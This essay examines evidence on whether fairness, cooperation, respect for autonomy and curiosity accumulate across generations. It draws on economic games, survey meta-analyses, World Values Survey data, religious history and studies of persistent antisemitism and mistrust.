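In *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and colleagues reported on games played in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. No society fitted the prediction that people act purely selfishly, but average offers varied widely. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered 26 per cent of the stake on average and rarely refused a low offer, while the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia offered an average of 58 per cent. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more and where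 their livelihood depended on working with people outside the family, as whaling does.

A high offer doesn't mean the same thing in every society. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some proposers offered more than half, and receivers often refused. The researchers think they refused because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to the giver.

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich et al., 2010) studied fifteen populations and added two games: the dictator game, and a game in which a third player watched one player divide money with another and could give up some of her own money to fine an ungenerous divider. It measured market integration by the share of calories that people bought instead of growing, hunting or gathering. People in more market-integrated societies made fairer offers. So did followers of a world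 religion, such as Islam or Christianity, though not on every measure. People in larger communities were more willing to punish, perhaps because gossip alone is no longer enough to make strangers behave fairly.

According to *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, the two projects together covered 24 societies, and the market link did not depend on income, wealth, education or the threat of punishment. Henrich and his co-authors take this to mean that people in market societies have internalised a norm of treating strangers fairly. Fair-minded people might instead have moved to places with markets. A study of 57 Ethiopian communities makes that less likely, because it found the same link even though customary rights tie people there to their land.

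Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, looked for the link within communities. They ran rule-breaking experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where only some villagers take part in the market. Market participants behaved more morally towards anonymous strangers than other villagers did. They also treated strangers and fellow villagers alike, while people outside the market favoured their fellow villagers. The summary in Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) adds that childhood background, kinship and religion did not explain the difference.

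In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke (2023) studied folklore rather than games, using data on 943 pre-industrial groups from folklorist Yuri Berezkin's worldwide catalogue of 2,564 motifs in traditional tales. He measured how many market concepts, such as trade, money and profit, appeared in each group's tales, and compared this with the moral concepts in them. His measure of moral universalism contrasts words like justice, equality and tolerance with words like family, homeland and obedience. Groups whose tales scored one standard deviation higher on market concepts scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism and 0.29 higher on prosociality. The link also held between neighbouring groups less than 100 kilometres apart. Education, which is also part of modernisation, was associated with less universalism, so the market measure was probably not just capturing modernisation.

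Enke concedes that counting words ignores their context. A tale about a merchant who mocks justice would count towards both markets and universalism. Fair-minded groups may also have taken up trade more readily. To test this, Enke compared groups near old trade routes, or in places where varied ecology gave neighbours more to exchange, with groups elsewhere, since neither condition should depend on a group's morals. He calls the resulting evidence that markets shape morality tentative.

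### Why a comparison is not a history

When these societies are ranked by market integration, each one's position reflects how its people live now and may be little evidence of how much its norms have changed over time. The ranking is not a historical sequence, because societies near the bottom, such as the Machiguenga, are not the ancestors of those near the top. Machiguenga norms have had as long to change as those of New York, and they suit life in small, scattered households.

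Even if markets make people fairer to strangers, the effect may not accumulate. If people learn whichever norms benefit them under current conditions, as the social heuristics hypothesis suggests, fairness would rise when trade arrived and fall when trade collapsed. Accumulation would require people to keep the norm after the conditions that produced it had gone, or at least to build on it from one generation to the next. To show this, researchers would need records of one society before, during and after a long period of trade.

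Not all comparisons find large differences. *Cross-cultural variation in cooperation* pooled 1,506 studies, from 70 societies, of strangers playing games such as the one with the common pot. It found very little variation between societies after allowing for differences in how the studies worked, and none of the social factors tested explained that variation. These results conflict with Henrich's less than they seem to, because experiments of this kind mostly recruit university students, nearly all of whom buy their food, and so would miss much of the contrast between foragers and city dwellers. But the results do suggest that further modernisation makes little difference to cooperation among people who already live in market societies.

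### Six decades of American experiments

Psychologists have run similar games with American students since the 1950s, and the results come closer to a record of change over time. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* (Yuan, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) combined 511 studies conducted between 1956 and 2017, with 63,342 participants. All used either a game with a common pot or the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The paper found that cooperation rose slightly, although many commentators had said that Americans were becoming less willing to cooperate with people they didn't know.

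Their later paper on China reports that cooperation in America rose by 19.67 per cent over the 61 years, after allowing for differences between studies. This is a relative increase, so if 40 in 100 players had cooperated at the start, about 48 would have done so at the end. The year of a study explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in cooperation between samples, and letting players talk to each other made more difference to cooperation than the six decades did.

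It isn't clear that the rise was steady or is still going on. *Supplementary Materials for Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?* describes two curves fitted to the results. In one, cooperation rose between 1968 and 1999 and then levelled off. In the other, which allowed for more bends, no single period showed a clear change. Part of the rise could also reflect a change in who took part, because 626 of the 660 samples consisted mainly of students, and American university students in 1956 differed in many ways from those in 2017.

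The causes are uncertain too. Higher levels of national wealth, urbanisation, income inequality and people living alone tended to be followed by more cooperation five to ten years later. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people who live apart from their families depend more on strangers and so learn to work with them. But almost anything that grew over these decades would correlate with cooperation. When the researchers removed the long-term trends and tested whether cooperation rose faster when, for example, cities grew faster, they found no reliable association with any of the social changes. This test is limited because it reduces 660 results to one figure a year, but it leaves little support for any particular cause.

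In China the rise was larger and faster. *Changes in Cooperation Among Strangers in Chinese Society* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 254 studies from 1999 to 2019 and estimated that cooperation rose from 33 to 45 per cent, or from 44 to 53 per cent without adjusting for differences between the studies. Over the same years, the urban share of the population rose from 35 to 63 per cent. Yuan and colleagues also point out that Chinese students encounter a lot about cooperation in textbooks and government messages, so some may have learned how they are expected to play.

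In both countries, trust in other people fell while cooperation rose, so people can evidently become more cooperative without noticing it in one another. The change happened over twenty years, which is less than a generation and too short for much to accumulate from parents to children. It looks more like a response to new conditions than accumulation.

### The illusion of moral decline

Most people believe that morality is getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) analysed 177 survey questions about whether morality had changed, put to 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 per cent of the questions, a majority said that morality had declined. Surveys in 59 other countries gave much the same result.

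In one study from *The illusion of moral decline*, Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at different times, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.20 for the year the participant was born, 4.89 for the year they turned 20 and 4.28 for 2020. Older participants saw a larger decline, but only because they had more years to consider. In another study, participants saw no decline in the decades before they were born, so on average they thought it began at about the time of their birth. Clearer Thinking's *Replication of a study from "The illusion of moral decline"* repeated this last study and gave it a high rating for replicability.

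Mastroianni and Gilbert tested whether morality had declined by comparing answers to questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. They found 107 such questions, put to more than four million Americans between 1965 and 2020. Some were about whether most people try to be helpful, and others were about specific acts, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue. The answers barely changed, and the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of their variation on average. If people had been getting steadily less kind for decades, the answers should have become more negative.

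Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that two biases combine to produce the illusion of moral decline. People pay more attention to bad news about strangers, and the media supply plenty of it, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, so the past looks better than it was. People rarely learn about their friends from the news, which would explain why participants thought that people they knew personally had become kinder since 2005.

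Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* disputes the evidence that nothing has changed. Most of the repeated survey questions cover only about 2000 to 2015, and just one goes back to the 1960s. The essay also objects to how Mastroianni and Gilbert decided which changes were negligible. In one survey, the share of Americans who say most people can be trusted fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in roughly fifty years, but they counted this as negligible because the year explained only 0.8 per cent of the variation.

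The arithmetic supports the essay here. Each answer is yes or no, and most of the variation comes from disagreement among people asked in the same year. If trust falls in a straight line from 45 to 30 per cent, with equal numbers of people answering each year, the year explains 0.8 per cent of the variation. Their test could therefore miss a fairly large decline. But trust is a belief about other people, and the game experiments show it can fall while behaviour improves.

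The essay also proposes that people see decline because moral standards change between generations. Someone born in 1940 learned that morality meant churchgoing, chastity and hard work. By those standards the country has got worse, because later generations were trying to meet different ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since participants were rating kindness and honesty, and it is hard to see why changing standards would make strangers seem worse and friends better. But a survey of kindness can miss changes in what people count as kind.

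In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) tried to change people's picture of the past using a historical language model, one trained only on text from before a chosen date. The model, Talkie, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English published before 1930. The researchers assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either Talkie or a current model, GPT-5.5. Participants also predicted how their model would complete sentences on contested subjects. For example, they guessed whether the model would call it good or bad for a married woman to take a job when her husband can already support the household, and why.

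Before the conversation, participants who were about to talk to Talkie rated people today 0.80 points lower than people a century ago for how much they valued kindness and honesty. Afterwards the gap had disappeared, because their rating of people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66 while their rating of people today stayed about the same. In the other group, the gap hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.54.

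This is much stronger evidence about how easily people revise their view of the past than about the past itself. Yakura and colleagues say that such a model can't establish what people of its time believed. The sentences covered subjects on which views have since changed, so participants may have rated the people of 1926 lower for their opinions about working wives rather than for any lack of everyday kindness. The two models differed in style and ability as well as date. The researchers also measured beliefs straight after the session, so the effect may not last.

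### Why some moral opinions gain ground

Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues (2019) offer an explanation for why opinion on some questions has moved in one direction for decades, in *The connection between moral positions and moral arguments drives opinion change*. Liberals and conservatives both accept arguments about harm and fairness. Conservatives also give weight to arguments about loyalty, authority and purity, which move liberals much less. A position has an argument advantage if arguments about harm and fairness support it better than the opposite position. Since both groups respond to those arguments, such a position should gain ground in both, and faster the larger its advantage.

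A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that 20 per cent of liberals support a reform. Each year, arguments about harm and fairness win over 6 per cent of opponents, while 2 per cent of supporters change their minds. Support rises to 24.4 per cent after one year and levels off at 75 per cent, where gains and losses balance. Conservatives also start at 20 per cent and hear the same arguments, but appeals to tradition raise the yearly loss of supporters from 2 to 4 per cent. Their support rises to 24 per cent after one year and levels off at 60 per cent. Conservatives appear to be following liberals a few years behind, even though no one in the example is copying anyone else.

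To test the model, Strimling and colleagues measured how well each kind of argument supports the two sides of many moral issues, then compared the results with 44 years of American polling. The model's predictions were highly accurate. The larger a position's advantage, the more popular it was among liberals and the faster it gained support among both liberals and conservatives. Opinion on gay rights, where one side has a large advantage, changed especially fast. The model predicts little change when both sides of a dispute can point to a victim.

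Of all the evidence over time, this comes closest to showing the kind of filter Sauer describes, which favours some moral content over other content. But it concerns opinions, which need not be intuitions or change how anyone behaves. It also comes from one country where people can argue in public. The model gives no reason to expect the same trend where a government silences one side, or where most people put authority above harm. Arguments about harm can also be false. If someone persuaded a town that its immigrants were poisoning the wells, then in the model that argument would favour expelling them.

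In the model, support also stops rising once gains and losses balance, so progress could continue only if people kept finding new issues or arguments. This may well happen, as when campaigners extend an argument about one group to another, but the polling record begins with issues that pollsters had already thought to ask about.

### Moralising gods

Historians of religion have tried to trace moral beliefs over thousands of years instead of decades. Some researchers, including Henrich and the psychologist Ara Norenzayan, argue that societies grew large with the help of belief in moralising gods, who care how people treat each other and punish wrongdoing. Believers expect such a god to punish even a theft that a neighbour would overlook. In the punishment inequality, they face an extra punisher who never misses a violation, so strangers can deal with each other more safely. If this view is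 right, moralising gods should appear before very large societies.

*Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019), published in *Nature*, reported that moralising gods tended to appear after the largest increases in social complexity, usually once a society had more than about a million people. The team used Seshat, a database of historical societies, to examine 414 societies from 30 regions over the past 10,000 years.

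Much of this result depended on how the team handled missing data. Most of the entries on moralising gods had no evidence either way, and the team treated these unknowns as absences. Societies without writing leave few traces of what they believed their gods cared about, and writing tends to arrive as societies become complex. Moralising gods would therefore seem to appear at about the same time as writing, whatever people had believed before. In *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), including Henrich and Norenzayan, showed that the finding did not hold without that assumption. Whitehouse's team retracted its own paper in 2021.

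The team then revised its data. *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with Seshat data*, which replaced the retracted paper, again found that complexity came before moralizing gods. In *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions*, Turchin and other members of the team used a wider range of measures and found that belief in supernatural punishment had not driven the growth of complexity. They concluded that warfare between groups, together with the resources to sustain it, had driven both. That would fit cultural group selection, but the critics' worry remains, because no statistical method can recover beliefs that people left no record of.

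Whichever came first, moralising religion is a poor measure of moral growth because, like punishment by neighbours, it can enforce any norm. Belief in a punishing god can deter people from marrying outside their caste as readily as from cheating a stranger.

### What is universal and what may have grown

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for seven kinds of behaviour in the records of 60 societies, including dividing disputed resources, returning favours and injuries, deferring to superiors and respecting other people's possessions. Wherever the records show how people judged one of these, they judged it good. Most of the seven appeared in most of the societies, and they were equally common in every region of the world. This wide agreement is evidence against fairness having grown out of nothing, since some societies should then lack it.

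The growth of markets, states and world religions did not introduce these values. They may be very old, or people everywhere may have arrived at them separately because everyone faces the same problems of living together.

An optimist would not want some of the seven behaviors to accumulate. Returning injuries, for example, includes revenge. Curry and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which 48 of 80 cultures prescribed revenge, and 90 of 168 societies considered it legitimate for a family to take vengeance as a group. Deference to superiors can also support tyrants as well as good leaders.

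Societies differ more in whom the values cover and in which value gives way when two conflict. In one of the surveys that Curry and colleagues cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 cultures, while loyalty to the wider society was at least moderate in 60 of 84. In their theory, people condemn a form of cooperation only when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. The official who gives her cousin a job is helping a relative, which every society admires. Whether her neighbours call it corruption depends on how much they think she owes everyone else.

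If anything has grown, it is more likely to be this concern for strangers than the values themselves. The folklore and the experiments in Greenland both link it to markets, and Enke's overview for the IMF (2025) also links it to looser kinship ties. But the folklore measure rises when tales mention justice more or when they mention family less, so a higher score could mean either that a society has added strangers to its concerns or that it has moved some of its concern away from relatives. Someone who grew up relying on relatives might see the second change as a loss.

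## Have curiosity and personal autonomy built up too?

Optimists about cultural evolution expect it to build up curiosity and respect for personal autonomy as well as fairness and cooperation. Curiosity and respect for autonomy are less obviously moral intuitions than the other two.

A kitten exploring a paper bag and a toddler emptying a kitchen drawer are both curious, and neither learned this from an earlier generation. Many animals have this drive, so in the terms used so far it is an impulse. Culture can add approval of curiosity, such as a norm that people may ask questions and that silencing them is wrong, and only this approval could accumulate.

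Valuing autonomy can mean wanting freedom for oneself, as when a young woman wants to choose her own husband, or respecting other people's freedom, as when her father thinks it would be wrong to choose for her. The two are easy to confuse, but only the second is clearly prosocial, since a despot may love his own freedom too. They can be connected, however. Alexander, Inglehart and Welzel (2015) argue in *Emancipating Sexuality* that people more readily support other people's freedoms when others support theirs in return.

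### Measuring support for autonomy

Most of the evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which has put the same questions to people in dozens of countries since 1981. The political scientist Christian Welzel combined twelve of its questions into an index of what he calls emancipative values. The Quality of Government Institute's *Emancipative Values Index* lists four areas, with three questions in each:

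- Choice: whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable.
- Gender equality: whether women should have equal access to education, jobs and power.
- Voice: whether free speech and people's say in national, local and workplace affairs should be priorities.
- Personal autonomy: whether children should learn independence and imagination, and whether obedience matters less.

The index runs from 0 to 1 and averages the four areas. Someone who scores 1 on voice and 0 on choice therefore averages the same on those two areas as someone who scores 0.5 on both, though the first person may want a say for herself and tolerate nobody else's way of life. Such people may be common, since Alexander and her co-authors found that individuals' scores on choice correlated only weakly with their scores in the other areas (0.23 to 0.33). The correlations between country averages were much higher (0.59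 to 0.73).

### Welzel's ladder of freedoms

Welzel explains the rise of these values by suggesting that people tend to value whatever helps them live well in their circumstances. Support for freedom should therefore rise as life becomes longer, safer and richer. He calls this the "utility ladder of freedoms". A farmer who needs all her time to feed six children has few choices to make, so a legal right to choose does little for her. If her granddaughter can expect to live to 75, has gone to university and earns a wage, the same right protects many options. In the *Preface* (2014) to his book *Freedom Rising*, Welzel writes that culture cannot override this logic, because the usefulness of freedom determines which taboos a culture keeps.

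Alexander and her co-authors also expect options that most people share to matter more than one person's private advantages, because support for freedom depends on others returning it. They expect support for sexual freedom to spread only where religion weakens. They expect young people to change most, because older people tend to keep the values they formed while growing up.

Scores on the three choice questions rose by an average of 0.10 over about 17 years across 50 societies. They rose by more than 0.05 in 37 of these societies and fell by more than 0.05 in five. In 11 rich societies surveyed in both 1981 and 2008, the average rise was 0.20 for choice, 0.18 for personal autonomy, 0.12 for voice and 0.10 for gender equality.

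By contrast, scores outside the established democracies have barely changed on average. *Why the Future Cannot Be Predicted* (2022), a critique of Welzel's forecasts of democratisation, examined 29 countries that Freedom House rated less than fully free in 1995. Their average score on the full index was 0.35 in their first survey since 1990 and 0.36 in their latest. Colombia rose from 0.29 to 0.43 and Brazil from 0.37 to 0.47, but scores fell in eight countries, including Bangladesh, from 0.38 to 0.30, and Egypt, from 0.29 to 0.23.

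Another objection in the critique concerns how Welzel estimated values for years without surveys. Suppose that 25-year-olds in some country score 0.5 today and 65-year-olds score 0.3. The older group may have scored 0.3 at age 25 too, in which case the country's values have changed. Or they may have scored 0.5 and become stricter with age, in which case young people then held the same values as young people now. According to the critique, Welzel's method attributes the whole age gap to change between generations and then adds a rise for every year. Any data treated this way will show a long upward trend. The resulting estimates show Spain becoming more emancipative just after Franco took power, and Rwanda during the decade of its genocide. Claims about a rise before the 1980s therefore deserve little weight.

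### Values moving apart

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, asked whether countries' values have become more alike. They used answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they measured how widely the countries' average answers were spread. The spread grew for 27 questions.

The spread grew most for seven questions closely tied to emancipative values. Six asked whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and the other asked whether obedience is an important quality in a child. Between the first and last waves of the survey, the spread increased by 141 per cent for homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for obedience. Most of the growth happened in the first five of the seven waves.

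Jackson and Medvedev compare Australia and Pakistan to illustrate the change. On a scale from 0 to 1, a higher score for divorce means people consider it more justifiable.

| | First survey | Latest survey |
|---|---|---|
| Australians who say obedience is important in a child | 39% | 18% |
| Pakistanis who say obedience is important in a child | 32% | 49% |
| Australia's score for divorce | 0.45 | 0.74 |
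| Pakistan's score for divorce | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The two countries moved in opposite directions on obedience. Both became more accepting of divorce, but Australia moved much further, so countries can diverge without any of them turning against autonomy. Over the whole period, average scores on these seven questions rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas and stayed about the same in Asia and Africa.

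The divergence rules out a worldwide build-up of respect for autonomy over these decades. But cultural lineages can branch, and respect for autonomy may have accumulated only in the Western branch.

Support for gender equality has risen more when averaged across countries than across people. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism*, scored 78 countries from 0 to 100 on three questions about women's access to jobs, university and political leadership. Between 1995 and 2022, the average country's score rose from 52.1 to 62.5, but the average score among all adults in these countries rose only from 52.7 to 55.2. Support fell in South Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Islamic countries in and near North Africa, and has fallen slightly in Latin America since the early 2010s.

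Part of the gap between the two averages comes from population growth, which was fastest where support was lowest. If each country had kept its 1995 share of the world's adults, the average adult would have reached 57.0. Within countries, too, women with less egalitarian views have more children and have them earlier. Because parents tend to pass their views on gender to their children, this pattern may have slowed the growth of respect for women's autonomy.

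### Reversals in recent surveys

Greek results from the World Values Survey's eighth wave, which began in 2024, show values moving in both directions, and a single average would hide most of this change. diaNEOsis' *World Values Survey* (2026) reports on 1,200 Greeks interviewed in spring 2025. The share who think university matters more for a boy than for a girl has risen from 8 to 16 per cent since 2017, and support for a strong leader free of parliament and elections rose by 8.7 points to 17.7 per cent. But acceptance of homosexuality and abortion also rose considerably, and the share who would give men priority when jobs are scarce fell by about ten points to 27.2 per cent.

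Support for gay rights has also slipped in many countries. The polling company Ipsos (2025) reports declines on many issues since 2021. myGwork's *LGBTQ+ progress holds steady although cracks emerge in global support* reports Ipsos's finding that support for same-sex marriage or some other legal recognition of same-sex couples fell from 74 per cent of respondents in 2021 to 69 per cent in 2025. Support fell by 20 points to 48 per cent in Peru but rose by five points to 67 per cent in France. Four years is too short to tell a lasting reversal from a dip, but a ratchet should allow little slipping back, and Peru's fall was large.

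Values may also be diverging within Western countries. In *Le schisme intérieur*, Algan and Chatain (2026) analysed the survey's first seven waves and concluded that Western societies are increasingly fragmented over values. Jackson and Medvedev found that disagreement within countries rose in some and fell in others, with no general trend, but their sample extended far beyond the West.

Freedom may have grown more in less contested areas of life. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 unwritten rules of everyday behaviour and found that the rules have loosened.

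### How curiosity became a virtue

The science writer Philip Ball recounts in *Curiosity* how, long before any survey, curiosity changed from a vice to a virtue in Europe during the lifetimes of Galileo and Newton. In an introduction to the book (2012), he writes that Aristotle saw curiosity as an aimless tendency to pry, with little role in philosophy, and that Plutarch considered it the vice of busybodies. Brotton writes in *What Killed the Cat?*, a review of Ball's book, that early Christians went further and condemned it as a mortal sin. Medieval theologians thought people should regard the mysteries of creation with humble wonder and not investigate them.

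The first scientists reversed this ranking. According to Ball, they saw wonder as the reaction of the ignorant and thought a philosopher should explain marvels until they stopped being marvellous. The change was gradual. The Marginalian's *The Difference Between Curiosity and Wonder* (2013) notes that Francis Bacon, often called the father of the scientific method, was still warning about curiosity's dark side in 1605.

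Europeans came to approve of curiosity about nature, but curiosity about other people's private lives still conflicts with respect for their autonomy. People still disapprove of busybodies, as Plutarch did, and they don't admire the curiosity of someone who reads her neighbour's letters.

The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues in *A Culture of Growth* that a new belief in progress through useful knowledge helped bring about the Industrial Revolution. Almelhem, Iyigun and colleagues (2026), in *Enlightenment Ideals and Belief in Progress*, looked for this belief in the language of 264,443 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that the languages of science and religion began to separate in the mid-eighteenth century. An earlier version of the study, *Enlightenment ideals and belief in progress* (2023), used 173,031 works and put the separation in the late seventeenth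 century, so the date depends a good deal on the books and methods used. That version also found that works combining science with political economy used more language about progress during the Enlightenment, and that works using industrial language were more oriented towards progress from the seventeenth century onwards.

This evidence concerns a related belief, not curiosity itself. An author could praise industrial progress and still tell children not to ask questions. Printed books also reflect the views of their authors and publishers, who were a small part of the population.

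### Who asks why

If approval of curiosity differs between societies, children may ask different questions. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, analysed the speech of 96 children aged three and five, recorded in 1978 and 1979. The children came from four communities: the Garifuna in Belize, the Logoli in Kenya, the Newars in Nepal and villagers in American Samoa. They compared these children with American children of about the same age from an earlier study.

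Information-seeking questions made up 10.0 per cent of what the children in the four communities said and 13.3 per cent of what the American children said, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the children in the four communities asked for an explanation, using words such as "why" or "how", in only 12 of their 269 questions (4.5 per cent). The American children did so in about 24 per cent of theirs. The Logoli children asked no such questions.

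Gauvain and her co-authors suggest that a child who asks an adult "why?" may seem to challenge the adult's authority, especially where people expect the young to obey. Only two of the 12 questions were addressed to a parent. The researchers cite similar behaviour in a US study, where Mexican American parents welcomed their children's questions about school but found questions about family routines defiant. On this account, curiosity is much the same everywhere, including among these children, and norms affect which questions children ask aloud.

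The size of the difference is uncertain. The comparison group was just four American children, whom researchers had recorded at length at home, usually with only their mothers, while the other children were mostly among playmates. Observers also wrote down only the first thing a child did or said to someone at each visit, so they could easily have missed a "why?" later in a conversation.

Wealth alone doesn't explain the pattern. Annual income per person was $5,210 in American Samoa and $130 in Nepal, yet the Samoan children asked three questions of this kind and the Newar children in Nepal asked seven. Three of those seven came from one shopkeeper's son, who spent his days among customers asking for things. With numbers this small, one child can change the ranking. Still, the boy's case fits Gauvain's later view, reported in Child and Family Blog's *In traditional societies, globalisation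 could transform children's learning*, that young children adapt how they learn to the society around them.

### Inheritance or response to conditions

A generation that values autonomy or curiosity more than its grandparents did may have inherited the norm and extended it. Or it may only be responding to a safer and richer life, much as people may become fairer when they begin to trade. In that case, the value has not accumulated across generations.

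Welzel's ladder mostly treats values as a response to conditions, so they could reverse if conditions worsened. According to Great Transition Stories' summary of his book *Cultural Evolution*, Welzel's long-time collaborator Ronald Inglehart linked the recent growth of authoritarian politics in rich countries to insecure jobs and rising inequality, and thought that even advanced societies could return to the values of people worried about survival.

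Societies with similar conditions have not always changed in similar ways, which suggests that conditions don't explain everything. Hong Kong and Canada both had a GDP per person of about $25,000 in 2000 and about $50,000 in 2020. Jackson and Medvedev report that over those years Canada's score for whether homosexuality can be justified rose from 0.49 to 0.74, while Hong Kong's rose only from 0.29 to 0.44. They also found that richer countries in Europe had more distinctive values than poorer ones, but found no clear link between wealth and distinctive values in Asia or Africa. Life expectancy has risen in every region since 1995, yet support for gender equality has fallen in several of them.

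Alexander and her co-authors say that people began to escape short and constrained lives only with the Industrial Revolution. European scholars had already come to approve of curiosity by then, so widespread wealth cannot have caused that approval. Those scholars may have been unusually secure, but a norm that spread through books and teaching looks more like something people inherited and built on.

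Inheritance alone doesn't fit the evidence well either. It can explain why Canada and Hong Kong differ, but a norm that people reliably keep and extend should not lose ground in so many countries. A mixture of the two explanations fits better. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that Western history, from ancient democracy to the Enlightenment, left an identity centred on individual rights, which growing wealth then strengthened. Elsewhere, wealth may have led people to affirm their own traditions. If so, people inherit a way of responding to prosperity, and respect for autonomy could still fade in the West if prosperity ended.

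The best test would use a country that became rich and then poor again. Researchers would survey people who grew up before the boom and people who grew up after the collapse, both at the same age. If values only respond to conditions, the two groups should give similar answers. If people inherit them, the later group should support autonomy more, because their parents grew up in good times. Researchers would have to wait for the later group to grow up, because adults who formed their values during the boom may keep them for life. High scores ten years after a collapse would therefore not be evidence of a ratchet.

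Migration offers a quicker test. If children whose parents came from different countries grow up in the same city, with similar incomes and schools, any lasting difference in their values probably comes from their families, which would be evidence of inheritance but not of accumulation. To test for accumulation, researchers would need places where income and safety stayed level for several generations while each generation extended freedom further than the last. For curiosity, they could record whole conversations in the same villages before and after schools and paid work arrived, and again in any village that later lost them. If children in those villages kept asking "why" questions, the norm would have outlasted the conditions that encouraged it.

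## Do cruelty and hatred accumulate as well?

The asymmetry claim compares norms, such as approval of curiosity and respect for other people's freedom, with destructive impulses, such as rage and greed. This comparison is unfair because people have cultivated the norms for centuries, while nobody has cultivated the impulses. A fair one would compare prosocial norms with destructive norms, or prosocial impulses with destructive impulses.

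| | Prosocial | Destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse | Sympathy for someone in pain | Rage at an insult |
| Norm | Rules of fair division, hospitality or asylum | Codes of revenge, caste or persecution |

Sympathy and rage don't accumulate culturally, but norms can, whether they are prosocial or destructive. Anyone who compares fairness rules with rage will therefore find that only the good side accumulates, whatever the history of revenge, caste and persecution. To defend that claim, an optimist would have to show that norms supporting revenge, caste and persecution last less long, or develop less, than norms of fairness.

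### Antisemitism in German towns

The best-known evidence that a hateful norm can last comes from Germany. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) identified 325 German towns that had a Jewish community both then and in the 1920s. In 235 of them, townspeople attacked Jews during the plague. The study compared these towns with the other 90 as they were nearly six centuries later.

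| | No plague-era pogrom | Plague-era pogrom |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Towns with attacks on synagogues in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

Voigtländer and Voth chose the 1928 election because the Nazi Party still campaigned openly on antisemitism, which it later toned down. After adjusting for population and the shares of Jews and Protestants, they found a gap of 1.4 percentage points in the Nazi vote between towns with and without a medieval pogrom. Pogroms in the 1920s were rare in both groups, occurring in 19 of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and one of the 88 without. One more attack in the second group would have halved the ratio between the two rates.

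Towns with different histories might also differ in other ways, so the study matched each town that had a plague-era pogrom with the nearest towns that did not, typically about 20 miles away. The differences remained. For example, the Nazis won 8.1 per cent of the 1928 vote in Wertheim, which had a plague-era pogrom, and 1.6 per cent in Königheim, 6.4 miles away, which had none.

Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and returned in larger numbers only in the seventeenth century, so for generations many townspeople must have learned to hate Jews without meeting one. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that they learned it partly from passion plays, which often blamed Jews for killing Christ, and from obscene sculptures of Jews on churches and houses. Some towns also held festivals to commemorate their pogroms, including Deggendorf in Bavaria, which celebrated its attack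 of 1337 every year until 1968.

The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in cities with a tradition of long-distance trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. Newcomers may have weakened the local tradition of antisemitism, and merchants who dealt with outsiders had more to lose from hating them. Such hatred seems most likely to persist in small towns where few people move in or out. The study cannot distinguish antisemitism from general hostility to minorities, since Jews were Germany's largest minority in both periods.

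### Mistrust after the slave trade

A harmful norm can also spread because it protects the people who follow it. Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, argue that this happened in places that lost many people to slave traders. At first, most captives came from wars and large raids. Later, people increasingly caught and sold one another, partly to exchange captives for guns to defend themselves. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 per cent of them, relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent, and courts had sentenced 16 per cent to slavery. Trusting neighbours was a serious risk in those conditions, so mistrust would have spread as a rule of thumb.

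To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon estimated how many slaves traders had shipped from each of 185 ethnic groups. They compared the estimates with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Members of groups that had lost more people, relative to the size of their territory, were less trusting of relatives, neighbours, local councils, and their own and other ethnic groups. When slave exports were one standard deviation higher, trust was about 0.10 to 0.16 standard deviations lower. This effect is small, and by their figures the slave trade explains only about 1 per cent of the variation in people's trust in their neighbours.

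Less trusting groups might have sold more people into slavery to begin with. To account for this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which affected how many people it lost to the slave trade but, they argue, did not affect trust in any other way. In Africa, people whose ancestors lived farther inland are more trusting, but distance from the coast made no clear difference in samples from Asia and Europe.

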